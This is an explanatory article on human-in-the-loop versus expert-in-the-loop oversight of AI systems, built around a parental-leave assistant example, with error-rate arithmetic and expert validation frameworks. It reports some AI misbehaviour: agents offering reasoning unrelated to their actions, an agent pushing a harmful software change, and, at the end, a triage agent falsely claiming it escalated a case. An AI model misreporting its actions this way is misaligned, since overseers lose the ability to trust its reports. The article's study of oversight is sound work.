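# Expert-in-the-loop and human-in-the-loop oversight of AI systems: how they differ and what each can guarantee

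## What the two terms mean and where they come from

Human-in-the-loop (HITL) oversight requires a person to review or approve individual outputs of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before they take effect. In expert-in-the-loop (EITL) oversight, people trained in the relevant field, such as clinicians or tax lawyers, define the system's intent, purpose, risks and limits before and during development, and keep revising them.

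Both approaches respond to the same problem. Most current AI systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, so nobody can list in advance everything they will do, and some of it will be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) documents that policymakers, consultancies and AI companies have mostly recommended a human in the loop as the remedy. Even chatbot makers tell users to check the answers. EITL is a less settled idea, advocated mainly by management writers, market researchers and software engineers. People use both terms more loosely than the definitions above allow, which causes much of the disagreement about oversight.

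Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that answers questions about parental leave. It runs on a large language model, a kind of AI that produces text in reply to text. An employee asks whether her unused vacation days lapse while she is away. The assistant drafts a fluent answer saying they lapse at the end of the year, but company policy carries them over. Under HITL, somebody reads the draft before she does, and she gets the right answer if that person spots the mistake. Under EITL, the company's leave specialists may have supplied the carry-over rule months earlier, or decided that the assistant must hand any question involving two policies to a person. Whether she gets the right answer then depends on whether they thought of her kind of question. *The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)* (Gren and Dobslaw, 2026), a proposal for expert-led development, mentions a similar case, noting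 that employees may well ask how vacation rules interact with parental leave and that the first round of tests may not cover it.

### Three origins of "human in the loop"

In control engineering, a loop is a circuit of measurement and correction. A thermostat reads the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and reads the temperature again. A pilot flying by hand is part of a similar loop because she reads the instruments, moves the controls and watches the instruments respond. When an autopilot makes the corrections, she supervises, ready to step in if it fails. This older technical sense is still in use. *Human In The Loop*, a reference entry from the engineers' association IEEE, lists control systems and simulation alongside machine learning and decision support as fields that use the phrase.

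In the debate about autonomous weapons, "human in the loop" came to mean that a weapon may find and track a target by itself, but a person has to authorise the strike. Part of the case for this rule is the moral argument that someone should be accountable for a decision to kill, however accurate the weapon is.

With machine learning, humans took on a third role, teaching the model. Annotators label photographs or rank a chatbot's answers, and developers train the model on the results. An annotator may never see the finished product and usually has no power to stop it.

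Mitchell and colleagues, who distinguish these three lineages, argue that the user of an AI agent now combines all three roles. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as editing files or making payments. Its user has to prevent unintended harm, like the pilot, and authorise consequential actions, like the weapons officer. Developers can also use the user's responses for training, as they do with an annotator's labels. Their definition of HITL is correspondingly broad and covers feedback, validation of outputs, decisions and data labelling.

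The convergence is awkward because a user who clicks "approve" at every prompt is nominally doing three jobs with different requirements. Rescuing a failing system takes skill and attention, authorising an action takes authority, and labelling takes consistent judgement across thousands of items.

Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, complain of a related ambiguity. Some people use HITL to mean human supervision of a model's training, while others use it to mean a person monitoring the system in use. In their example, a company adapts an existing model into a customer-service chatbot. A person could take part in the training, in connecting the chatbot to the company's computers, or in the live conversations. They argue that the AI risks making a material decision only in the live conversations, and that even there the risk depends on the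 task. Approving a reimbursement may justify a human check, but telling a customer where to find a form does not.

Published definitions use both the broad and the narrow sense. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), uses the broad sense, which covers any system in which people give guidance, correct errors or make final decisions. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses the narrow sense, which places the human in the system's operational cycle. The narrow sense is more useful for asking what oversight can guarantee, since someone who only labelled data beforehand cannot catch a wrong answer when the system is in use.

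Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, object to the term "human-in-the-loop" because in several systems called that, the human is in control and the AI only supports them. For example, when a doctor makes the diagnosis and consults a program for a second opinion, the AI is in the doctor's loop. They think the wrong label leads evaluators to concentrate on the model's performance and neglect the expert's contribution to the result.

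### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The best-known attempt to sort out the vocabulary is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI presented on 8 April 2019. Under *Human Agency and Oversight*, the guidelines define three approaches. Human-in-the-loop is the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system, which the group noted is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". Human-on-the-loop is the capability to intervene during the design cycle and to monitor the system's operation. Human-in-command, the broadest, is the capability to oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it in a given situation, or whether to use it at all.

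Most later writers use human-on-the-loop more simply, to mean that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, for instance, describes supervisors who intervene only when necessary. This simpler meaning has the advantage of keeping watching separate from designing. But the 2019 wording already gave people a role in the design cycle, which advocates of EITL now present as a step beyond human-in-the-loop. It did not require the people in that role to be experts in the field.

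*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) illustrates all three with clinical trials. In its human-in-the-loop example, a program selects candidates for a trial and a researcher reviews the selections against each patient's health and history. In the human-on-the-loop example, a program processes reports of non-serious side effects on its own and passes on the ones it cannot handle. In the human-in-command example, a program predicts safety risks and a researcher approves, modifies or rejects its recommendations. This last example is hard to distinguish from human-in-the-loop. In the expert group's sense, the person in command would be whoever decided that the trial should rely on such predictions.

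If the parental-leave assistant answers employees directly while someone in human resources (HR) follows the conversations and can interrupt, that person is on the loop. The HR director who decides whether the company should offer such a tool at all is in command.

### Where "expert-in-the-loop" comes from

"The case for white box AI", by Tse, Liao and colleagues, made an early proposal under the name EITL. It appeared in *Dialogue*, the management journal of Duke Corporate Education (Duke CE), an executive-education provider. The online text is undated, but 2021 is the most likely year. It cites a *Harvard Business Review* article from June 2020, and Duke CE's *Thought Leadership* library lists it near a piece on the lessons of the pandemic and another on Bill Gates's turn to climate change. *Dialogue*'s website shows what appears to be the same pandemic piece close to the announcement of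 the second-quarter 2021 issue.

The article starts from the complaint that machine-learning systems are "black boxes", meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but not how the system combines the inputs. A manager who cannot explain an algorithm cannot justify using it, and will struggle to find the cause when it goes wrong. Tse and colleagues propose "white box" AI, which people can understand, justify and audit. They hold that a simple model in a transparent system is better than a far more sophisticated model whose workings nobody can see. They do not want people involved in every task. For example, a business can fully automate copying details from PDF documents into a computer, because the work is routine and has a well-defined end.

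Where human judgement does matter, they recommend EITL, which they describe as building on HITL. They identify three types of expert in a business: technical specialists, who design, train and deploy the model; subject-matter experts, who own the business problem; and end-users, such as staff who deal with customers, who work with the output. They say EITL differs from HITL in the interaction among these people, whose feedback is combined with live data from the system to fine-tune the model.

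The four writers give the example of a global bank whose compliance team used to check customers' personal documents by hand. The team now supervises algorithms that do the checking and works with the technical experts to review and correct the outputs, which improves the model's accuracy. All four writers worked at Nexus FrontierTech, which built the algorithms, and they give no figures for the improvement.

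This first version of EITL still centres on output review. The compliance team corrects the algorithm's output, as a HITL reviewer would, but the reviewers know the field and their corrections go back into the model. It is not obvious that this makes the algorithm more transparent. Developers can see from the corrections which documents the algorithm misjudged, and enough corrections will make it misjudge fewer, but they do not show how it combined its inputs. To see that, the bank would need a model simple enough to read, which is a separate recommendation in the same article and does not require experts in the loop.

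Later writers emphasized involving experts earlier in the process. In Research World's *The Problem with "Human in the Loop"*, Ray Poynter, who chairs the professional standards committee of the market researchers' association Esomar, recalls an industry breakfast where someone repeated that AI needs a human in the loop and Debrah Harding, who heads the trade body MRS, asked, "Will my mum do?" Poynter objects that firms ask people to sign off work from a process they did not design, when they may not understand how the AI reached its conclusions and have no time to check each step. He calls this "liability in the loop". He also argues that if AI produces ten times as much next year, people cannot do ten times as much careful reviewing. He prefers what the podcaster Jordan Wilson calls expert-driven loops, in which an expert designs the workflow, supplies the context and knows the standards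 that the outputs must meet.

The consultancy Wipfli gives its clients similar advice in *Human-in-the-loop isn’t enough anymore*. It says an organisation should write down how it makes decisions, including the factors that count, the exceptions and whatever would change the outcome, and have the AI work within that framework. Gren and Dobslaw go furthest, making domain experts the architects of a system's behaviour and the final judges of its quality. All these writers still want outputs checked. Wilson's expert also has to know when the AI is wrong. Wipfli keeps the reviewer but has her ask whether the model reasoned as the organisation would, rather than whether the answer looks right. Gren and Dobslaw want regular spot-checks after release.

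Companies that sell AI services also use "expert-in-the-loop", but they mean different things by it. In one vendor's article, *Experts-in-the-Loop*, it means replacing the generalist annotators of ordinary HITL with specialists. The recruitment platform Fuzu describes a tiered review in which generalists do most of the reviewing and send flagged items to experts. It argues that a clinician will catch a plausible but wrong dose of medicine that a layperson would miss. In PromptLayer's *Expert-in-the-loop*, the expert writes the model's instructions, the test cases and the rubric (a list of criteria for scoring outputs). Galileo's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* uses HITL for oversight of what AI agents do in live use and EITL for oversight of the quality of evaluations, including those by an automated judge. A buyer who orders "expert-in-the-loop" could therefore get anything from better-qualified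 labellers to experts who help decide what the system is for. These firms have products to sell, so their pages are evidence only of how people use the term.

### Who oversees, and when

The two terms involve two separate choices. The first is who takes part, who may be anyone or a domain expert. The second is when they take part, which may be before and during development or when the system produces an output. The parental-leave assistant can illustrate every combination.

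| Who oversees | Before and during development | At output |
|---|---|---|
| **Any person** | A project manager from the IT department writes the assistant's instructions and picks the documents it draws on. | An office clerk reads each drafted answer and releases it. |
| **Domain expert** | The company's leave specialists decide which questions the assistant may answer, write model answers and revise both when policy changes. | A leave specialist reads each drafted answer, corrects it where necessary and releases it. |

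HITL in the strict sense covers the whole right-hand column, whether the reviewer is a clerk or a specialist. EITL belongs in the bottom-left cell. Specialist labelling alone falls short of what EITL's advocates have in mind, although it appears to fit the same cell. A cardiologist paid to label scans does not necessarily decide what the scan-reading system is for or when it should give no reading.

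The table also shows a weakness in those advocates' argument. They tend to compare a specialist who helps with design (bottom left) with a clerk who signs off (top right). That comparison changes both who is involved and when, so any benefit might come from the expertise alone. Harding's joke is only about who is involved, and a company could answer it by hiring better reviewers. Poynter's point about volume is about when people are involved, and it applies to expert reviewers as much as to non-experts, perhaps more, since experts are scarcer.

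Dinstein and Kim say the expertise a reviewer needs depends on the organisation's aim. An organisation that wants accuracy needs someone who knows the subject, while one that wants to comply with restrictions on automated decisions needs someone who knows those rules. They would have experienced service staff with the authority to intervene over refunds oversee the customer-service chatbot, and people with recruiting experience oversee a program that screens job applications. The choice is less clear for the leave assistant, because an employee's question about vacation days may involve both what the company pays, which a payroll officer knows, and what the statute requires, which an employment lawyer knows.

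### What each arrangement promises

HITL is meant to catch errors, stop harm before it happens and ensure that someone is answerable for the result. Stanford HAI's glossary entry reflects the first aim, giving accuracy and reliability as the purpose of including a human reviewer. The EU's data protection supervisor combines all three in EDPS (2025), which defines effective oversight as human involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes by preventing or mitigating harm, promoting fairness and improving the quality, reliability and accountability of decisions. It contrasts this with oversight that is only a formality or a symbolic gesture.

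An organisation can keep one of these promises and break the others. Catching an error depends on noticing it, while stopping harm also depends on having the authority to act. Dinstein and Kim observe that the phrase "human in the loop" does not specify whether the person may override the system or only report a problem. Answerability is the easiest to arrange because it requires only a signature. Kandikatla and Radeljić relay a warning about the "moral crumple zone", the position of a person who takes the blame for a failure that began in the machine, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. In the leave example, the clerk who released the wrong answer is answerable in this way, but the employee has still planned her year around that answer.

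The promise to catch errors can at least be measured. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed method for evaluating generative AI inside companies, treats the human in the loop as a component whose detection performance must be measured, rather than assuming that a reviewer makes an imperfect system safe. It counts two deployments of the same model as different systems if their review designs differ. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices and corrects. If the clerk caught three in ten of the assistant's mistakes and the leave specialist caught eight in ten, the same software would leave seven in ten mistakes uncorrected under the clerk's review and two in ten under the specialist's.

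EITL, by contrast, is meant to ensure that the system serves a stated purpose, that it meets the standards of the field, that its limits are known, and that people can get an explanation of what it does. The first three concern the system as a whole and give little assurance about any single answer. Specialists in employee leave can establish that the assistant should inform employees and not rule on their claims, that a good answer mentions the application deadline, and that questions about adoption abroad go to a person. Even then, the assistant can get the number of vacation days wrong.

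The promise of explanation contains two ideas that are easy to confuse, transparency and explainability. Transparency is openness about how a system works and how developers built, tested and limited it. Explainability is the degree to which people can get a correct and understandable reason for a particular output. The European Commission's guidelines put both under the heading of transparency, calling for openness about data, systems and business models and for decisions to be explained in a way that suits the people concerned.

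A company can be open about how its experts prepared an AI system and still be poor at explaining the system's individual answers. If its experts keep proper records, it can publish the policies it loaded into the leave assistant, the questions they tested and the topics on which the assistant will not answer. But the employee with the lapsed vacation days wants to know why the assistant told her what it did. A link to the relevant paragraph of the policy would let her see that the answer was wrong, but not how the model arrived at it. Asking the model may not help either, since, as Mitchell and colleagues note, AI agents can offer reasoning that does not reflect what drove their actions. Gren and Dobslaw call for "radical transparency" about what experts tested and how they set their standards, but concede that language models are too complex to audit like a classical IT system.

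## Theory: what a person checking outputs can guarantee

A person checking an AI system's outputs does not automatically make them safer. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person needs four things to do that: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

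Causal power is the ability to change what happens. The clerk who reads the parental-leave assistant's drafts has it if she can rewrite an answer or hold it back, but not if her "reject" button files a complaint while the answer goes out anyway. Sterz and colleagues would call that button a "pseudo-option".

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what would prevent it. To check a statement in a draft that an employee's vacation days will lapse, the clerk has to know the carry-over rule, or at least be suspicious enough to look it up.

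Self-control means the clerk can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep can take it away, and so can work dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander. After eighty correct answers about application deadlines, she may look at the eighty-first without reading it. She also needs fitting intentions, meaning she wants to prevent errors. If her manager judges her by how fast employees get their replies, she has a reason to let a doubtful draft through.

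Sterz and colleagues treat expertise as something that helps a reviewer meet the conditions, mainly by improving her knowledge, rather than as a condition itself. Replacing the clerk with a leave specialist would therefore help with the carry-over rule but do nothing about boredom or a target for response times. The specialist may well find the routine drafts more boring than the clerk did.

### Gates, switches and layers

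The guarantee a reviewer can give also depends on what happens when she does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish between a person who must act before any output takes effect and a person who can only correct a system that otherwise runs without her. They compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch, and they reserve "human-in-the-loop" for the first. If every draft waits until the clerk releases it, she is a gate, and employees get no answers on a day when she is ill. She is a switch if drafts go out after ten minutes unless she objects, in which case employees would get every answer unchecked that day.

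A gate therefore guarantees only that no answer reaches an employee unless somebody acts, not that anybody has thought about the answer. Baum and Laux hold that a person who clicks "approve" on everything is a gate but not an overseer, and that a well-prepared person at a switch may protect people better. They see oversight as corrective by nature, because the overseer watches the process from outside and is ready to step in.

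A clerk who reads each draft carefully is both part of the process and its overseer. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles but expect tension between them, because the clerk has to keep answers going out and stop them when necessary. Where a company cannot separate the roles, Baum and Laux recommend adding an independent person who looks for patterns across many decisions.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build that arrangement into a general framework. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law require it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

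One account describes at least three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, a person corrects or stops single outputs, as when a radiologist fixes an AI-written report on one patient. In the systemic layer, developers and others look at results over days or weeks and change the system, the task or the organisation. In the compliance layer, someone enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

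Output review belongs to the real-time layer. The clerk could correct the same mistake about vacation days forty times without anyone fixing the assistant, because she sees one draft at a time and isn't responsible for tracking how often a mistake recurs. A company that wants the mistake to stop has to assign someone to collect her corrections and act on them.

Gaube and colleagues also name three ways oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. The first is handover, where a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as when the assistant passes a question about adoption abroad to a leave specialist. The second is error detection, where the clerk has to notice a wrong answer that the assistant has presented like any other. The third is synergy, where the clerk corrects the wrong answers and leaves the right ones alone well enough that she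 and the assistant together do better than either would alone.

### How many errors remain after review

The requirement that a reviewer leave right answers alone is easy to overlook, but simple arithmetic shows why it matters. Let *e* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *d* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right answers that she changes into wrong ones.

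The reviewer misses a fraction 1 − *d* of the wrong answers, so errors amounting to *e*(1 − *d*) of all answers survive. A fraction 1 − *e* of the answers was right to begin with, and she spoils *f* of those, which adds (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review is the sum:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The table applies this to 1,000 answers from the leave assistant. The rates are invented for illustration.

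| Case | Wrong before review | Missed by the reviewer | Added by the reviewer | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 5%, *d* = 60%, *f* = 1% | 50 | 20 | 9.5 | about 30 |
| *e* = 5%, *d* = 30%, *f* = 4% | 50 | 35 | 38 | 73 |
| *e* = 1%, *d* = 60%, *f* = 1% | 10 | 4 | 9.9 | about 14 |

In the top row, review removes about two errors in five. In the middle row, a reviewer who misses more errors and spoils more right answers leaves employees with 73 wrong answers, compared with 50 without her. The bottom row has the same reviewer as the top row, but the assistant has improved. She now adds more errors than she removes, because there are few errors to catch and 990 right answers she could spoil.

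Review lowers the number of errors only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. With an error rate of 5%, *d* has to be more than 19 times *f*, and with an error rate of 1%, more than 99 times. A reviewer who reduces errors in one model's outputs may therefore fail to reduce them in the outputs of a more accurate model.

The count treats all errors as equally bad, but they seldom are. Wrongly telling an employee that she will lose ten vacation days is worse than misquoting the HR office's extension, so a reviewer who reliably catches serious mistakes may be worth having even if she adds a few trivial ones. A company can also reduce *f* by telling the clerk to pass doubtful drafts to a specialist instead of rewriting them herself. Referring a correct draft delays the answer, which is better than replacing it with a wrong one.

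Synergy is harder to achieve than a reduction in errors. In the top row, the clerk and the assistant together get about 30 answers in 1,000 wrong. If a leave specialist working without AI would get only 20 wrong, the company has gained speed but lost accuracy. To guarantee that every released answer is right, the company would need a reviewer with a *d* of 100% and an *f* of zero.

### Shared blind spots and rising volume

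The detection rate depends partly on whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the AI. If the assistant draws on an old version of the leave policy and the clerk checks its drafts against that same version, she will approve every answer that follows the outdated rule, however careful she is.

In *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*, Heil (2026) describes a similar case from a workshop. Users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant checked that an answer had sources but not whether those sources had been updated that year, and none had been. Heil argues that the AI had framed the answer and the users checked it within that frame.

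The overlap can also develop slowly. Baum and Laux contrast a reviewer who forms her judgement independently with one whose judgement the system has shaped. Their example is an intensive care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that its predictions have changed her own sense of which patients are in danger. Even when she overrides the system, she relies on judgement it helped to form. A new HR clerk who learned the leave rules from the assistant's answers would be in the same position.

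Seeing the AI's answer first can pull a reviewer towards it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that she might form her own judgement before looking. The idea is plausible, but *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which physicians who did this performed no better.

A second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two reviewers miss different errors. If each catches 60% of errors and their misses are independent, 8 of the original 50 errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 20 get past, as many as with one reviewer. In a November 2026 essay quoted by Heil, the management scholar Nicolai Foss makes the same point about organisations. Three departments may recommend the same investment because all three used the same AI, and Foss warns against mistaking several human approvals for several independent evaluations.

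Volume lowers the detection rate more directly. A clerk with seven working hours and 100 drafts has about four minutes for each. With 1,000 drafts, she has about 25 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to open the policy document. If her detection rate fell from 60% to 30% as the company went from 1,000 answers to 10,000, she would miss 350 AI errors instead of 20.

This problem is worse when a system usually performs well, because people are then most likely to show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere in that case. When nothing goes wrong for a while, inattention can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

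Reviewing outputs can also demotivate people who have enough time and know the subject. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors at one university who reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant for three months. The tutors had to comment on only five conversations a week, but they disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their comments made any difference. A better interface made the task more stimulating but did not remove that doubt. The sample was small and the study did not measure how many errors the tutors missed, but it suggests that motivation can suffer well before reviewers are overloaded.

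### Measuring detection with planted errors

A company cannot work out its detection rate from reviewers' corrections alone. If the clerk corrects 30 answers out of 1,000, the assistant may have made 31 mistakes or 300. To estimate the rate, the company can plant answers it knows are wrong among the real drafts and count how many the reviewer corrects. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

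If the company plants 100 wrong answers over several weeks and the clerk corrects 60, her detection rate is about 60%, give or take 10 percentage points for chance. With only 20 planted errors, the margin would be about 20 points, too wide to tell a useful reviewer from a poor one.

The result also helps the company estimate how many mistakes she misses in her ordinary work. If she catches 60% of mistakes, her 30 genuine corrections imply that the assistant made about 50 and she missed 20. If she catches only 30%, they imply that it made about 100 and she missed 70. The company can estimate *f* similarly, by including answers that specialists have confirmed as right and counting how many the clerk spoils.

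The method has practical limits. The software has to intercept any planted error that the clerk releases, or the test will misinform an employee. Reviewers who know that some drafts are traps may read more carefully, which inflates the estimate unless the planting is permanent. Most importantly, the people who write the planted errors can include only mistakes they have thought of. If they misunderstand the carry-over rule in the same way the assistant does, no planted error will test for that mistake, and the measured rate will be too high.

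Planting errors may also train the reviewers. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who see system errors in training can become better at spotting them later, so clerks may improve if their company shows them which planted errors they missed.

### Catching errors and answering for them

Another reason companies and regulators often want a reviewer is to have someone answer for the result. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, cites research showing that oversight policies often fail both to prevent harm and to establish who is accountable.

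Sterz and colleagues link the two aims through moral responsibility. In their account, a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk if she has causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control, and she is effective if she also has fitting intentions. A clerk who could not have recognised the wrong answer, or could not have stopped it, was therefore not morally responsible for it, though her employer may still blame her.

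The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this mismatch. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in a moral crumple zone the human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. A company creates one, even unintentionally, if it has a clerk check an unreliable assistant's drafts, gives her 25 seconds for each and disciplines her for the errors. Gaube and colleagues warn of the same danger in oversight that gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

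A person can also be left to communicate a decision that she has almost no power to change. Guillaud (2026), in *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, recounts an experience of the researcher Antonio Aloisi, whose airline had used an algorithm to overbook a flight. Staff were at the airport to help, but the two free seats went to the first two people on the waiting list, regardless of anyone's circumstances. Aloisi concluded that the human in the loop was only a spokesperson for the algorithm.

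In other cases the reviewer has the power to decide but hardly uses it. Foss describes this with a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew for organisations, between formal authority, which is the right to make a decision, and real authority, which is effective control over it. For example, a subordinate who collects and analyses the information about an investment may in practice make the choice before the manager signs it off. Foss suggests that an AI agent can take the subordinate's place, but notes that agents do not have incentives in the way employees do.

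Foss builds on an experiment that the AI company Anthropic published in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Professional analysts in the experiment chose the option that their agent favoured 86% of the time. Foss does not take this as a general rate of deference, and he points out that deferring can be sensible, since the AI may be right.

Real authority can shift to an AI system unnoticed when the system selects what a person reviews. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), technology executive Tony Bader gives the example of a recruiter who reviews an AI-generated shortlist. She can reject anyone on the list, but she will not reconsider a candidate she never sees. The leave clerk is slightly better off because she can read the employee's question as well as the draft. But if the draft omits a second policy that applies, she has to think of it herself.

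Rules about justification can shift real authority further toward the system. If the clerk has to file a report whenever she changes a draft but not when she approves one, approving is easier. Sterz and colleagues expect that some reviewers in that position will let through answers they would otherwise have overridden. Such a rule would probably lower *f*, since the clerk would make fewer needless changes, but it would also lower *d*. Asking her to explain a random sample of her approvals would spread the burden more evenly between approvals and changes.

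### When the system is an agent

An AI agent may ask its user to approve individual steps as it works, rather than only check one finished answer. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this makes the user a worse overseer, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer".

They first argue that the user has too much to check. She has to supervise the agent while trying to get her task done, and it produces plans, commands and intermediate results faster than she can read them. Repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", and she stops looking closely at what she approves and relies on shortcuts. For instance, developers who supervise coding agents may assume that the agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

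Over time, she also loses practice. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation removes the routine work that maintains operators' skills, yet relies on those skills when something unusual happens. They also describe a possible feedback loop, in which developers train the next model on users' approvals and inattentive approvals reinforce poor work.

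Mistakes can accumulate over a long task even when a person reviews every step. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a mistake. The chance of at least one mistake is about 18%. If the user reviews every step and catches 60% of mistakes, the chance that at least one remains is about 8%. This assumes that she introduces no new mistakes and is as alert at the twentieth request as at the first. Approval fatigue makes the second assumption doubtful.

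*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reaches a similar view from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. A user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue that goal, and a small mistake can spread through several connected systems before she notices. The two works are not fully independent, since Samir Passi co-wrote both.

Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from older kinds of automation or from developers' own accounts of using coding agents. It makes the decline credible but doesn't establish how fast it happens or whether breaks, rotation and practice could prevent it. They would keep oversight, but they want developers to build in deliberate pauses at important points, and employers to rotate reviewers and keep their skills in use.

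Better agents would not remove the problem. In an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), the law professor Thomas A. Smith considers a machine whose advice is reliably better than the user's own judgement. Deferring to it may be reasonable each time, but doing so throughout a career can leave the user unable to judge when the machine is wrong. Telling people to pay more attention is a weak remedy because they were never careless.

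The best defence of review is that even an imperfect reviewer can refuse an output. Howarth (2026) argues in *Judgment Preservation in Augmented Intelligence Systems* that people need not perform every step themselves, so long as they can still set limits, recheck the work at consequential points and contest the outcome. Neely (2026) describes in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* how a human reviewer rejected a harmful change that an AI agent had tried to get into open-source software. Without a reviewer, nobody could have refused the change, though one success does not establish a detection rate.

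This reply supports a few well-placed checks better than constant approval. If the leave assistant became an agent that could also file applications and adjust pay, the company might let it look up policies freely and require a person's consent before it changed anyone's salary. The reviewer would then see fewer, higher-stakes requests and have more time for each.

Review also leaves a record. If the company stores each draft with the reviewer's changes and the time she spent on it, it can find every employee who received the wrong answer about vacation days and write to them. A list of approvals alone is less useful and can mislead, because drafts she approved without reading look the same as drafts she checked.

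## Theory: what experts can settle before an AI system is used

A reviewer can deal with an AI system's mistakes only after the system has made them. Experts who work on the system before it is used can prevent some mistakes, if they foresee what the system will need.

### The Expert Validation Framework

Gren and Dobslaw published a procedure for this work, the Expert Validation Framework, in January 2026. Developers build the system but cannot overrule the experts on the experts' own subject. The procedure has four stages.

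In the specification stage, experts define what the system covers and what a good answer looks like. An answer can be legally correct and still be wrong for the organisation. For instance, HR experts might decide that the system should always advise employees to consult HR when it gives them certain accurate interpretations of the rules. Developers would be unlikely to think of this themselves. Each area of knowledge also gets a named expert, who remains responsible for it after launch.

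The framework has no fixed form for a specification. For the leave assistant, the specialists might write the following.

| Heading | What the specialists write down |
|---|---|
| **Purpose** (why the company has the assistant) | Employees get correct answers about leave within a minute, and HR spends less time on routine questions. |
| **Intent** (what it should do with a question) | It explains the policy and quotes the paragraph it relies on. It does not decide whether anyone is entitled to leave. |
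| **Risks** | An employee relies on a wrong answer and loses vacation days or misses a deadline. The policy changes and the assistant keeps using the old version. |
| **Guardrails** | Questions that involve two policies, or adoption abroad, go to a person. Answers about pay tell the employee to confirm with HR. The assistant has no access to payroll records. |

These guardrails differ in strength. Without access to payroll records, the assistant cannot change anyone's salary, whatever text its model produces. Sending questions that involve two policies to a person is less reliable, because the software first has to recognise them.

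*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) proposes a particularly strict guardrail for railway signalling data. A language model suggests a change to the data, a separate program checks it against mathematical rules, such as a minimum distance between beacons on the track, and an engineer then confirms it. The check can reliably block changes that break a written rule, but the paper lists "coverage holes" among the remaining risks. The program cannot stop an error if nobody has formalised a rule against it.

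In the second stage, experts build the knowledge foundation, the documents the system draws on. Gren and Dobslaw say the first audit often leads to a wider clean-up of an organisation's documents and reveals unwritten practices. The leave specialists might learn that some managers have let staff carry over more days than the policy allows, and would then have to decide what the assistant should tell people. Formatting also matters. In one HR deployment, converting Word documents with embedded tables into clean structured text improved accuracy "substantially", though Gren and Dobslaw give no figure.

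The third stage is what Gren and Dobslaw call a Socratic dialogue between the experts and an AI model. The model proposes test cases, and the experts correct them and add their own. In an example about patient intake forms, the model suggests testing for patients with several insurers and for children of divorced parents. Such suggestions can remind experts of things they know but had not thought to mention. The experts then judge the system's answers for completeness and tone as well as accuracy, and the developers revise the system. Gren and Dobslaw report that this typically takes three to five cycles. Basic faults, such as missing documents, come up in the early cycles, and problems with tone, caveats and unusual cases come up in the later ones.

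Monitoring, the fourth stage, begins at launch. Experts spot-check the system's answers and read users' complaints. Each fault they find becomes a new test case and may lead them to revise the specification. Experts therefore do not need to foresee everything at the start, but some employees will get wrong answers before the experts notice a gap.

Gren and Dobslaw base all this on experience and early tests. They report no controlled comparison with another way of building such systems and no error rates from before and after the experts' work. In their account, experts were satisfied after three to five cycles, but that does not establish how many errors were left.

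### Human-on-the-bridge

Experts can also design the tests and leave the testing to software. Bousetouane (2026) calls this role "human-on-the-bridge" in *ProofAgent Harness*. He works at ProofAgent.ai, which develops the testing software he describes. The expert explains the field, chooses what to measure and sets the scoring rules, but does not read every output. She can also add "traps", scenarios designed to provoke a particular failure.

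In Bousetouane's experiments, an AI model played a difficult user for 25 turns. Three AI "jurors", instructed to be rigorous, lenient and contrarian, then scored the whole conversation from 0 to 10 and reconsidered scores that differed too much. The software flags severe failures and disputed scores for people to inspect. One trap caught a medical-triage agent that claimed to have escalated a case and added a clinical note. Someone reading only its replies could not have known the claim was false, but the log of its actions showed it had done neither.

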